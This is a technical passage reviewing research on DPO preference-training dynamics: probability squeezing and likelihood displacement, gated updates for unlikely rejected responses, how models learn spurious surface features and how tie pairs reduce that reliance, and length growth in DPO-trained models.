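DPO always pairs the push against one response with a push towards another. When the two share a context, this removes the squeezing completely. The push towards the chosen token changes each logit by −p_i, plus 1 for the chosen token. Adding this to the push against the rejected token cancels the p_i terms. This leaves the lookup-table step from earlier, which raises the chosen logit, lowers the rejected logit and leaves the rest unchanged. If the third token in the example is chosen and the fourth is rejected, a unit step gives probabilities of 0.61, 0.17, 0.21 and 0.003. The chosen token's probability more than doubles, and the most likely token loses some.

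But after the first token on which the two responses differ, their contexts differ too. The two pushes then act on different predictions, and their effects meet only through shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland describe this with a kernel, which measures how strongly learning in one context changes the logits in another. If single numbers k_w and k_l stand for a context's links to one position in the chosen response and one in the rejected response, the logits in that context change in proportion to

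$$k_w\,(e_w-p_w)+k_l\,(p_l-e_l)$$

Here p_w and p_l are the model's predictions at the two positions, and e_w and e_l are vectors with a 1 for the actual next token and 0 elsewhere. The p terms cancel only if the links are equally strong and the predictions match. If the predictions match but k_w is half of k_l, half of the squeezing term remains.

Ren and Sutherland say that squeezing "still dominates" when the contexts are dissimilar, but they leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work. Their proof covers only the push against one output, so experiments are needed to measure how much squeezing remains in a real DPO step.

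Squeezing differs from the mechanism that Razin and colleagues found. In their single-prompt runs with one-token answers, both answers had the same context, so the squeezing terms cancelled and the geometry of the unembeddings determined which tokens gained. In the three-token example from the previous section, the most likely token, at 0.60, lost probability to a token at 0.35, which squeezing alone wouldn't predict. Ren and Sutherland consider the two accounts compatible but don't combine them. In longer responses, both mechanisms can operate in the same training step.

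### Unlikely rejected responses

Off-policy rejected responses often contain tokens that the policy would almost never generate. By the threshold above, suppressing these tokens lowers the probability of most alternative tokens.

DPO's weight on a pair doesn't prevent this, because it depends on changes relative to the reference model. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight, whether its rejected response is likely or almost impossible. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, calls almost impossible rejected responses "easy negatives". It argues that DPO's weight often fails to reduce their gradient enough, even when the loss is already small. The weight also falls slowly. At β = 0.1, it is still 40% of its initial value when the log-ratio gap reaches 14.

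*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that when an objective lowers a token's probability instead of its log-probability, each other token's logit rises in proportion to the product of the two tokens' probabilities. In the four-token example, the leader's logit would rise by 0.007 instead of 0.70. The leader still gains most, but the increase nearly vanishes once the unwanted token is rare. DPO uses log-probabilities, so the unwanted token's rarity doesn't limit the increase in this way.

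### What happened to the other responses

To find out where the probability goes in language models, Ren and Sutherland tracked many responses that the models never trained on. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models, and trained them on 5,000 examples from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they regularly measured the log-probability of these responses:

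- the chosen and the rejected response
- two rephrasings of each, written by ChatGPT
- chosen responses to other prompts, from the training set and the test set
- an unrelated English sentence
- random words, and the words of the chosen response in random order

During DPO, almost all of these texts became less likely. The likelihood of the chosen response often rose at first and then fell, but more slowly than that of its rephrasings. The rejected response fell faster than its rephrasings, and those rephrasings fell faster than the rephrasings of the chosen response. The upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one thus affected similar texts more weakly, as one would expect when the same parameters determine the likelihood of every text. These two pushes don't explain why unrelated sentences also fell so quickly.

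The exception was the model's most likely tokens, which gained probability. Ren and Sutherland took the current model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response and summed the log-probabilities of these tokens. Over eight epochs of DPO, this sum rose from −113 to −63. For a 100-token response, that would raise the typical probability of the top token from 0.32 to 0.53. By comparison, SFT on the chosen responses raised their log-probability from about −130 to −90.

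This "greedy" measure takes the most likely token at each position given the preceding text of the chosen response, so these tokens needn't form a coherent answer, and the model might never write them in sequence. Ren and Sutherland also identified the most likely token afresh at each measurement, so the rise shows that the predictions became more concentrated, but not that the same tokens stayed most likely.

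The result explains how the chosen response can become less likely while the model grows more confident along its text. As probability concentrates on the model's most likely token at each position, the chosen response gains likelihood where it contains that token and loses likelihood where it doesn't, and a few such losses can outweigh many small gains. The probability that the most likely tokens gained came from the other tokens at the same positions. It can't have come from the total probability of the tracked responses, since a response with a log-probability of −100 holds less than 10⁻⁴³ of the total.

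Ren and Sutherland also varied the length of SFT before DPO, and found that the likelihood of the tracked responses fell faster after ten epochs of SFT than after one or none. They attribute this to longer SFT making the predictions more concentrated and the rejected responses less likely. But for the chosen responses, the KL identity from the section on training steps predicts something similar, because thorough SFT leaves them little room to rise, so the faster fall of the other responses is better evidence for squeezing.

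### Training on both responses before DPO

If unlikely rejected responses cause the damage, making them more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this by adding the rejected responses to the SFT data, so the model first learned to write the answers that DPO would later train it to avoid. They trained Qwen1.5-1.8B for two epochs with either this extended SFT or ordinary SFT, then applied the same DPO to both models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku judged the models' answers to 1,000 test prompts from HH-RLHF.

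| Epochs of DPO | Win rate of extended SFT, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Extended SFT made the model slightly worse before DPO, as expected, but better after it. The learning curves also fit the theory. The leading tokens lost probability at the start of DPO, because the model now gave the rejected responses high probability, and by the end they had gained less than in the ordinary run. The other tracked responses lost probability more slowly.

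A later replication supports only part of this. *Gradient-Gated DPO* tested extended SFT on Pythia-410M with the HH-RLHF dataset and found that it reduced the drop in log-probability for unrelated responses (20.3, compared with 27.6 for ordinary SFT and DPO) but not for chosen responses (12.2, compared with 11.9). The two experiments used different models, and the replication didn't compare win rates between ordinary and extended SFT.

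### Repeated phrases and misplaced endings

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, especially when their predictions are concentrated on a few tokens. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing makes this more common, since it increases the probability of the leading token at most positions. A model that has just written a phrase often assigns a high probability to repeating it, and raising the leading token's probability further makes the repetition harder to stop. They found such responses after DPO with both versions of SFT. There were fewer with extended SFT, but they don't report how many fewer. They also left degenerate responses out of the win rates, which probably understates the benefit of extended SFT.

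*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a related problem, in which DPO sometimes made Meta's models repeat text at the end of a response or stop abruptly. Meta's developers masked special formatting tokens, such as the markers that open a message or end a response, so that these tokens no longer counted in the DPO loss for either response. They hypothesised that tokens common to both responses create a conflict, because the loss pushes their likelihood up and down at the same time.

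A marker that opens the response should cause no conflict, because it belongs to the shared opening and cancels in the margin. An end marker follows a different text in each response, so the upward push from the chosen response and the downward push from the rejected one generally don't cancel. If the downward push is stronger, the model becomes less likely to stop, and the next most likely continuation, which may be a repetition, gains probability. Squeezing could also cause early endings, because where the end marker is already the most likely token, pushing down any other token makes stopping more likely. This account fits both the repetition and the early endings, but Meta's report doesn't include an experiment that tests the cause. Meta also added an SFT term for the chosen response, partly to keep the formatting stable.

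### Probability on responses outside the data

The lost probability can also go to responses for which the data contain no comparisons, as Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) show in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* Their first example has three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and the third a probability of zero. The data contain one pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has a probability of zero, so a policy that gives the first 10% and the third 90% is optimal. PPO with a KL penalty can't produce this policy, because the penalty is infinite for any policy that could produce a response the reference model never does.

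Like Fisch and colleagues' degenerate minimisers, this example shows what the loss permits, not what training does. Xu and colleagues therefore also trained small neural networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses. The preference data covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO gave some uncovered responses more probability than the reference model did, in one case 0.23 compared with 0.11. The separately trained reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO still learned the best policy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to PPO's explicit KL penalty.

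With eight responses, the most likely one must have a probability of at least 0.125, so the response that rose from 0.11 to 0.23 was not the most likely under the reference model. Squeezing therefore can't explain this gain by itself, at least not at the start of training. When the distribution is fairly flat, lowering the probability of some responses raises that of all the others, and training doesn't directly lower the probability of responses outside the data. A large language model's predictions are usually far more concentrated, so squeezing should matter more there. The most likely response may itself lie outside the data, in which case both explanations predict the same gain.

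### Weakening the push against unlikely responses

*Gradient-Gated DPO* reports the same pattern in recent experiments and describes an attempt to stop it. With ordinary DPO on Pythia-410M and HH-RLHF, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.9 and that of rejected responses by 26.4, while that of the leading tokens rose by 5.9. The log-probability of unrelated responses fell by about as much as that of rejected ones (the paper gives two figures for this drop, 24.8 and 27.6).

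The effect varied greatly between models. On HH-RLHF, the chosen responses fell by 6.2 with Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 with LLaMA-7B, a model of the same size. With LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, they rose by 1.1. DPO on off-policy data therefore doesn't always cause squeezing, and model size alone doesn't predict it.

The proposed remedy multiplies the log-ratio of each rejected response by a gate between 0 and 1. In one version, the gate depends on s, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy currently gives the response's tokens:

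$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big)$$

When the typical token has a probability of 0.2, the gate is 0.99 and training proceeds almost as usual. At 0.1 the gate is 0.5, and it falls to 0.007 as the probability approaches zero. The policy still learns to avoid the rejected response, but the push away from it weakens as the response becomes rare. The smaller log-ratio also slows the margin's growth, so the push towards the chosen response stays strong for longer.

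With this gate, the chosen responses on Pythia-410M gained 1.2 instead of losing 11.9, and unrelated responses lost only 1.4. A version of the gate based on the least likely tokens gave similar results. The likelihood of the chosen responses rose in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets.

This fits the theory that pushing down unlikely responses causes the damage. But it isn't a clean test, because the log-ratio gap also widened much less, by 8.5 compared with 14.5. IPO, which aims for a finite gap regardless of how unlikely the rejected response has become, also ended at 8.5, and its chosen responses lost only 1.0. Much of the benefit may therefore come simply from a smaller gap. Evidence on answer quality is also limited. The gated models won between 52% and 69% of comparisons with their ungated versions, but on only 30 prompts.

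### Evidence against a steady pull from the rejected responses

Log-probabilities show the combined effect of the chosen and rejected responses. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They trained a model to the end and recorded its most likely response to each prompt in a new set. Then they went back to earlier checkpoints and split the DPO gradient into the parts from the chosen and rejected responses. The inner product of each part with the gradient of the recorded responses' log-probability shows whether that part moved the model towards those final responses or away from them. This estimate agreed almost perfectly with the actual effect of a single step.

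If squeezing determined where the model ended up, the push against rejected responses should have moved it towards these final responses. Wang and colleagues found no clear effect of this kind in Pythia-2.8B for new prompts from UltraFeedback, the dataset used in training. Most of the movement towards the final responses came from the push towards chosen responses. For helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, which differ somewhat from the training prompts, the push against rejected responses moved the model away from its final responses early in training and towards them later. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar late shift.

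The method can detect a steady pull. When Wang and colleagues trained models only to avoid certain responses, as developers do to make a model forget private information, the negative push consistently moved the models towards their final responses. In DPO, the push towards chosen responses evidently changes this, and a calculation for one negative step doesn't describe a whole training run.

The probes don't rule out squeezing, though. Squeezing raises the probability of whichever token is currently most likely, and that token can change during training. Each step can therefore concentrate the predictions without pushing the model towards its final responses. Wang and colleagues also tuned their settings for stable training, which may have prevented the strong squeezing that Ren and Sutherland found over eight epochs.

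The two lines of work lead to opposite advice. The gate weakens the push against rejected responses as they become unlikely, which usually happens late in training. Wang and colleagues instead start with only the push towards chosen responses and gradually replace it with the push against rejected ones. This schedule raised the win rate of every model they tested on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. The result suggests that a strong late push against rejected responses isn't always harmful, at least when training stops in time.

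### When concentration helps

Whether squeezing harms a model depends on which output is most likely. If a model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 0.6 and spreads the rest over several wrong ones, moving another 0.2 to the correct answer raises the accuracy of sampled answers from 60% to 80%. If a wrong answer leads with 0.5 and the correct one has 0.3, the same process makes the model wrong more often and more confident in its mistake. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, gives the same answer as before in both cases as long as the same option remains most likely, so concentration alone can improve sampled responses but not greedy ones.

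This helps explain why DPO can work despite squeezing. SFT has usually made the model's most likely continuations reasonable, so moving probability to them means that random sampling produces fewer poor responses. In Ren and Sutherland's experiment, the Qwen model after ordinary SFT and four epochs of DPO still beat the same model before DPO in 67% of comparisons according to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in 64% according to Claude. These figures don't separate the benefit of concentrating probability from the benefit of learning the preferences.

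The harm is greater when the model's most likely output has a fault that DPO was supposed to remove, because squeezing then reinforces that fault. Ren and Sutherland warn that this effect could build up in methods that repeatedly train a model on its own responses.

### What on-policy pairs change

Rejected responses sampled from the policy consist mostly of tokens with high probability under the policy. Some are the most likely token at their position, and pushing that token down raises all the alternatives, as in the last row of the four-token table. On-policy data also has an averaging effect. If the rejected token were a random draw from the policy, it would be the first token in the example 70% of the time, and that token's logit would fall by 0.30. The other 30% of the time, a different token would be rejected and the first token's logit would rise by 0.70. These changes average to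 exactly zero, and the same holds for every other logit. The average change that remains comes from the raters' judgement of which response is worse. Off-policy rejected responses lack this balance because they contain the policy's most likely token too rarely.

Ren and Sutherland think this is one reason on-policy DPO tends to beat off-policy DPO, but they didn't measure it. The responses keep changing during on-policy training, which makes it hard to track a fixed set. Their extended SFT is an indirect test, since it makes off-policy rejected responses likely, as on-policy ones already are.

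On-policy pairs also lose their advantage as training continues if developers sample them only once from the SFT model, as the LLM-jp-4 team did. DPO soon makes the rejected responses unlikely and then keeps lowering their probability. Mistral's online variant avoids this by generating new pairs from the current policy. On-policy pairs don't prevent displacement through similar embeddings either. Razin and colleagues sampled the refusals from the model itself, and the model still shifted towards compliance.

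Researchers disagree about how much squeezing remains with constant resampling. *SPS* (2026) reports it in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and scores them relative to one another. It argues that when a few tokens already dominate, negative updates to rare tokens still move probability to the dominant ones and reduce variety. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis to GRPO and derives a score for finding harmful tokens before an update. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the negative updates in PPO and GRPO mostly opposed the shift towards the model's final responses. They interpret this as keeping alternatives open.

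## Why DPO learns features that merely accompany chosen answers

Likelihood displacement and squeezing explain which responses gain or lose probability, but not which properties of a response DPO learns to favour, or when these include surface features such as length, formatting and the style of the model that wrote it.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, use a model simple enough to solve by hand to work out when DPO learns surface features. They divide a response's features into causal ones, which determine its quality, and surface ones, which they call "spurious".

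### DPO as logistic regression

The model is a log-linear policy. A fixed list of numbers φ(x, y) describes each response, and the policy gives each number a weight:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\theta^{\top}\phi(x,y)\big)$$

Training can change the weights θ but not the features. Let θ̃ be the change in the weights since the start of training, and Δφ the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The normalising constants cancel within a pair, so the margin is βθ̃ᵀΔφ and the DPO loss is

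$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\tilde\theta^{\top}\Delta\phi\big)$$

This is logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Here the inputs are feature differences, and the outcome is which response the rater chose. A feature gains weight if it helps predict the choice, whether or not it made the response better.

To find the weights, Moya and colleagues approximate the loss for small margins. Its gradient is −β times the average of σ(−m)Δφ, and σ(−m) is close to ½ − m/4, with an error below 0.02 for margins between −1 and 1. Setting the gradient to zero gives

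$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu,\qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi],\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}]$$

The vector μ contains the average difference in each feature between chosen and rejected responses. The diagonal entries of the matrix Σ are the average squared differences, and the other entries measure how strongly the differences in two features are associated. A smaller β increases all the weights by the same factor and leaves the final margins unchanged.

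With one causal feature c and one surface feature s, the weight on the surface feature is

$$\tilde\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s-(\Sigma_{cs}/\Sigma_{cc})\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{cs}^2/\Sigma_{cc}}$$

The numerator compares the average surface difference with the difference one would expect from the causal feature alone. For example, suppose that both average squared differences are 1, that Σ_cs is 0.5 and that the average causal difference is 0.04. The table shows how the weights then depend on the average surface difference, leaving out the common factor 2/β:

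| Average surface difference | Causal weight | Surface weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.033 | 0.013 |
| 0.02 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.053 | −0.027 |

Moya and colleagues split the surface weight into two parts. Mean bias comes from μ_s, when chosen responses have more of the surface feature on average. Correlation leakage comes from Σ_cs, when the two features vary together. At an average surface difference of 0.03, mean bias contributes 0.040 and leakage −0.027, for a total of 0.013.

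The "leakage" term is negative when the two features are positively correlated, as in this example, because it subtracts what the causal feature already explains. The name is misleading here, since it suggests that some of the causal feature's weight spills over to the surface feature. With no mean bias, the policy learns a negative weight on the surface feature. If longer answers tend to be better but raters don't choose longer answers on average, then raters must tend to choose the shorter of two equally good answers.

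### More data from the same source

More pairs make the estimates of μ and Σ more precise but don't change their true values. With an average surface difference of 0.03, the surface weight therefore settles at 0.013, not zero. Moya and colleagues divide the policy's shortfall on new data into two terms. The first comes from the limited number of training pairs and shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of that number. The second comes from differences between the training data and the new data, and more pairs from the old source don't reduce it.

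The surface weight does harm only if the correlation changes. If better responses in the new data have less of the surface feature, so that its average difference is −0.03 instead of 0.03, the average margin in the example falls from 0.0035 to 0.0019. As long as the correlation holds, relying on the surface feature doesn't lower the policy's accuracy, so a test set from the same source won't reveal the problem.

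### When raters ignore the surface feature

Moya and colleagues state in Theorem 4.1 that surface features "generically" get a nonzero weight when the average surface difference is nonzero or the two kinds of feature are correlated. "Generically" means for all values of μ and Σ except a set of measure zero, which randomly drawn values would almost never fall into. In the exceptions, mean bias and leakage cancel exactly, as they do in the example at 0.02.

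But real values of μ and Σ aren't random draws, because the raters' choices link them. Suppose that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that their reward is wᵀφ_c, which depends only on causal features. Take a pair before anyone has rated it, and let D be the difference between its two responses in some arbitrary order. The rater chooses the first response with probability σ(wᵀD_c), so the expected value of Δφ is

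$$D\,\big(2\sigma(w^{\top}D_c)-1\big)\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,D\,(w^{\top}D_c)$$

Averaging over pairs gives μ_c = ½Σ_cc w and μ_s = ½Σ_sc w. The labels don't affect Σ, because swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes the sign of both factors in ΔφΔφᵀ. Eliminating w gives

$$\mu_s=\Sigma_{sc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,\mu_c$$

The surface weight is zero exactly when this condition holds. In the example, w is 0.08 and the average surface difference is ½ × 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.02. Raters who ignore the surface feature still choose responses with more of it, because it accompanies quality, but the two channels cancel.

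The result also holds without the small-margin approximation. With βθ̃_c = w and no change in the surface weights, the policy predicts the raters' choice probabilities exactly, which minimises the expected DPO loss. If Σ is invertible, no other weights minimise it. With unlimited data and full training, DPO would therefore leave the surface weights at their reference-model values, so any existing preference for long answers would remain.

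This limits what the theorem establishes, because Moya and colleagues assume that changing only the surface features leaves human preferences the same, and set the true weights on these features to zero. They treat exact cancellation as an exception, and note that their theory depends only on average feature differences and doesn't require Bradley–Terry raters.

That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the cancellation can still occur without Bradley–Terry. If the expected surface difference is a linear function of the causal difference, as it is for normally distributed features, any labelling rule that uses only causal differences gives the same equation for μ_s, even if the labels contain no noise. The small-margin formula gives a nonzero surface weight only if some further condition of the derivation fails.

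### Conditions that produce a surface weight

The simplest possibility is that raters reward the surface feature itself. Bradley–Terry raters would produce the values in the first row of the table if they weighted the causal feature at 0.067 and the surface feature at 0.027. They would care about the surface feature 40% as much as the causal one, and DPO would reproduce their preference correctly. We can't tell from the preference data whether this is a bias or a legitimate taste, so someone has to decide which features should not count.

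Moya and colleagues tested their formula in simulations of this kind, with five causal features, five surface features and 10,000 training pairs. The learned surface weights agreed with the predicted ones when simulated raters rewarded both kinds of feature, after a correction for larger margins. They also agreed when the researchers set μ and Σ directly, without simulating raters.

Even when raters ignore the surface feature, DPO can still give it weight if training stops early. At the start of training, the gradient is proportional to μ, so every feature that is more common in chosen responses gains weight. In the example with an average surface difference of 0.02, the first step raises the surface weight half as much as the causal weight. Under plain gradient descent on the approximate loss, the surface weight climbs to 0.0077 while the causal weight reaches 0.025, and then the surface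 weight returns to zero. DPO runs are usually short, so they may end before this correction is complete.

One of Moya and colleagues' simulations shows a similar pattern. The simulated raters used only causal features, and training ran for 15,000 steps. The surface weights rose above the predicted level and then fell, but were still too large at the end. They attribute this to margins that had grown too large for the approximation. Incomplete training could also explain it, since the weights were still falling.

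Limiting the size of the weights can have the same effect. Suppose a penalty on large weights adds 1 to both diagonal entries of Σ in the example with an average surface difference of 0.02. The causal weight drops from 0.040 to 0.019, and the surface weight rises from zero to 0.005. This happens because the penalty is smaller when weight is spread over two correlated features than when it is all on one.

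In their main test of whether more data helps, Moya and colleagues trained linear models on 200 to 50,000 pairs whose labels depended only on causal features. The pairs also contained a surface correlation, and they then tested the models on data with that correlation reversed. With more pairs, accuracy rose slightly on data like the training set but stayed just below chance on the reversed data. They also capped the length of the weight vector at 1 and added a small penalty. The cap could produce some reliance on surface features, though it's unclear how much of the drop in accuracy it explains.

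A model can also learn surface features because its training comparisons have poor coverage. In a simulation of reward-model training, a causal feature and a surface feature always changed together by the same amount. The raters gave the surface feature no weight, but the model did, and more comparisons of the same kind didn't correct this. Only a comparison that changes one feature without the other could show which one matters.

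Finally, a surface feature can contain information about quality that the causal features lack. This may explain the result of Moya and colleagues' neural network experiment. They gave each response a hidden quality score, which determined the true order of preference, and passed its features through a fixed nonlinear mixture, so the network did not receive the causal features separately from the others. The causal features measured the quality score with a noise level of 1.0, while one shortcut feature tracked it much more closely, with a noise level of only 0.15.

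The best predictor of the raters' choices on the training distribution relies heavily on surface features that correlate with quality. The network was about 70 percentage points more accurate when these features agreed with quality than when they conflicted with it. When the correlation was reversed, its accuracy was about 25%, far below chance, and it stayed low as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

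### Hotel recommendations from a language model

Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to choose the better of two hotels from written descriptions. A hotel's true quality depended on its price, distance, star rating and the amenities relevant to the user. Seven other attributes, including street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees, did not affect quality but tracked it almost perfectly in the training data. They trained the model for one epoch on 5,000 pairs, with β = 0.1.

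The model chose the better hotel in 92% of test pairs like those in training. Its accuracy fell to 74% when the seven attributes were no longer related to quality, and to 64% when the relation was reversed. Both of these scores are above chance, so the model had also learned something about real quality.

The labels in this task always followed true quality, so biased raters can't explain the drop. The surface attributes predicted quality almost perfectly, and few pairs could teach the model to tell the two apart. It may also be easier for a small model to use the description "Premium" than to weigh price, distance and amenities against each other. In most preference datasets, surface features predict the choice less reliably.

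*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with other ways of training on the same data, which the previous experiment doesn't do. It tested SFT, DPO and KTO on synthetic tasks with weak or strong surface correlations. KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs. Stronger correlations often, but not always, made models worse. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, while SFT did better on complex tasks that required a lot of context. So models trained with SFT can also rely on surface features, and SFT isn't always safer than preference training.

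### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in surface features. A random draw decides which response in each tie counts as chosen, and the DPO loss stays the same. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss on a tie is the same as for a pair on which raters are evenly split. Its minimum is therefore at m = 0, where the policy has no preference between the two responses beyond what the reference model had. Suppose the policy has come to favour the longer response in a tie by a margin of 2. If the draw picks the longer response, the update strengthens this preference with a weight of only 0.12, whereas if it picks the shorter one, the update weakens the preference with a weight of 0.88. On average, training reduces the preference for length. The two responses have the same causal features, so the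 update does not change the causal weights.

In the equation for the weights, ties add nothing to μ because the random labels average out. They add only to Σ_ss, the average squared surface difference. Take the example with an average surface difference of 0.03, and add one tie for every ordinary pair, with an average squared surface difference of 3. This has the same effect on the weights as raising Σ_ss from 1 to 4:

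| Training data | Causal weight | Surface weight | Fall in average margin if the surface correlation reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 0.033 | 0.013 | 46% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 0.039 | 0.003 | 10% |

The causal weight rises towards 0.04, the value that DPO would learn if the surface feature didn't exist. When there are several surface features, the proof that ties reduce reliance on them needs an extra stability condition, which excludes sets of ties that would increase the pull towards surface features through those features' correlations with the causal ones.

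The reduction in surface weights matched the theory in a simulation where surface differences had five times as much variance in ties as in ordinary pairs. The formula predicts that surface weights fall to 64% of their original size when ties make up a tenth of the data, and to 17% when they make up half. Ties with small differences in quality also reduced the surface weights, as long as the surface differences were much larger.

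The neural network needed more data before ties made a visible difference. With enough training pairs, making 25% of them ties raised its accuracy when the correlations were reversed from about 25% to about 70%. The gap between cases where surface features agreed with quality and cases where they conflicted with it shrank from about 70 to 45 percentage points, which means that much of the network's reliance on surface features remained.

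In the hotel task, Moya and colleagues compared two kinds of tie, each making up 30% of the training data. Informative ties randomly gave one hotel the best surface attributes and the other the worst. In less informative ties, the attributes still followed the small difference in quality between the hotels.

| Training | Accuracy, same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
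| DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| DPO with less informative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| DPO with informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The models compared on the two kinds of tie were trained on the same amount of data, so extra training alone can't explain the difference of almost 10 points on the reversed test. A separate experiment varied the share of informative ties. Accuracy on reversed correlations rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when ties made up half the data, and the first 10% of ties provided about half of the gain.

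The ties clearly helped, but the model's choices still depended on the surface attributes in some way. If it had learned to ignore them, it should have done equally well on all three tests. Instead, it did worst when the attributes had no relation to quality, and better even when the relation was reversed.

### What ties cost

With 5,000 ordinary pairs, a 30% share means adding about 2,100 ties. Training on them takes little extra compute at this scale. Finding pairs of equal quality is harder, because nobody observes true quality directly. If developers suspect a particular surface feature, they can edit a response to change that feature and keep its content. If they don't know which features matter, Moya and colleagues suggest varying several candidates, or building approximate ties from responses to different prompts, which can vary many surface features at once. They leave open how to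 build ties automatically at scale.

A biased judge can also make this method fail. Suppose a judge overrates length and so rates a long answer with an error as equal to a short answer without one. Training on this "tie" pushes the margin between them to zero, which teaches the policy to make the same trade-off between length and accuracy. Ties can remove reliance on a feature only to the extent that the judge can assess quality independently of it.

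Ties may also cause likelihood displacement, which the log-linear theory doesn't address. Two versions of the same answer are likely to have similar hidden embeddings, and Razin and colleagues found that such pairs can make both responses less likely. Both responses in a tie are good, so this could move probability away from good answers. Moya and colleagues' hotel experiment measured how often the model picked the better hotel, and a model can keep picking correctly while the probability of good long answers falls.

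### Choosing which ties to use

If most of the benefit comes from a small share of ties, it makes sense to select the best ones. A follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026), proposes two ways to do so. Both start from a pool of candidate ties, which the researchers create by changing the surface features of the chosen response in an ordinary pair. Both also require a model already trained with DPO on the ordinary pairs.

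The more thorough method estimates each tie's influence, meaning how much adding it would reduce the model's reliance on surface features. In the log-linear model, the average update from a tie is proportional to

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d$$

where m is the tie's margin under the trained model and d is the difference in surface features. The influence score also accounts for how the other weights adjust when this update changes the surface weights. Computing it requires a gradient for each tie and an estimate of the second derivatives of the DPO loss, which is expensive for a language model. For small additions, choosing the ties with the highest scores is the best possible selection.

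The less demanding method, pure margin selection, chooses ties using only the size of the margin. If two responses are equally good but the model strongly prefers one, surface features must explain the preference, so training on the tie can correct it. For the same surface difference, a tie with a margin of 2 produces an update about 15 times as large as one with a margin of 0.1. If the surface differences in the pool follow a suitable normal distribution, no other method that uses only margins does better on average. In practice, a large margin could also mean that the two responses aren't equally good, in which case the method would select the wrong pairs.

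In the log-linear simulations, influence scores correctly predicted whether a tie would increase or reduce reliance on surface features in 99.8% of cases. Pure margin selection did almost as well as selection by exact influence scores, and needed 100 ties to match the accuracy that random selection reached with about 300. For a neural network with 500 ties, both methods were about 7.5 percentage points more accurate than random selection on reversed correlations.

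Moya and colleagues also tested pure margin selection on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using a version of the hotel task and an emoji task. In the emoji task, the model had to prefer the safe response in each pair. The safe response usually had more emojis than the other in training and fewer in the test. The researchers made ties by removing all emojis from the safe response.

| Task with reversed correlation | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins |
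|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

The influence method, which needs more computation, performed about as well on hotels and worse on emojis. The advantage over random selection shrank as the number of selected ties approached the size of the pool, because all methods then use nearly the same ties.

These numbers overstate how much computation selection saves. The researchers first trained a model on the ordinary pairs to compute the margins, then trained a second one from the same starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. With a few hundred ties, the second run over the ordinary pairs may use more computation than selection saves. Selection is more worthwhile when the pool of ties is very large, or when a developer already has a DPO-trained model and wants to correct its reliance on a known surface feature.

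## Length, formatting and the style of the generating model

DPO can increase response length much more than the training data would suggest. Chosen replies in HH-RLHF are only 5% longer than rejected ones on average, and chosen summaries in TL;DR are 8% longer. Yet Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that, after DPO on these datasets, Pythia 2.8B wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. The answers became longer as β decreased.

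### How length enters the implicit reward

A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02. The log-ratio of a 300-token response then rises by 6 and that of a 100-token response by 2. If the longer response is the chosen one, the gap between their log-ratios grows by 4, even though every token changed equally. If every token loses 0.02 instead, the gap shrinks by 4. The same change per token therefore moves a longer response's log-ratio further, but summing over tokens doesn't by itself favour long responses.

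Park and colleagues measured how well response length predicts DPO's implicit reward. The correlation was weak or absent on the training data, but length explained 30–46% of the variance in reward on the trained policy's own answers. They conclude that DPO exploits its implicit reward outside the training data, much as a policy in RLHF exploits a reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses.

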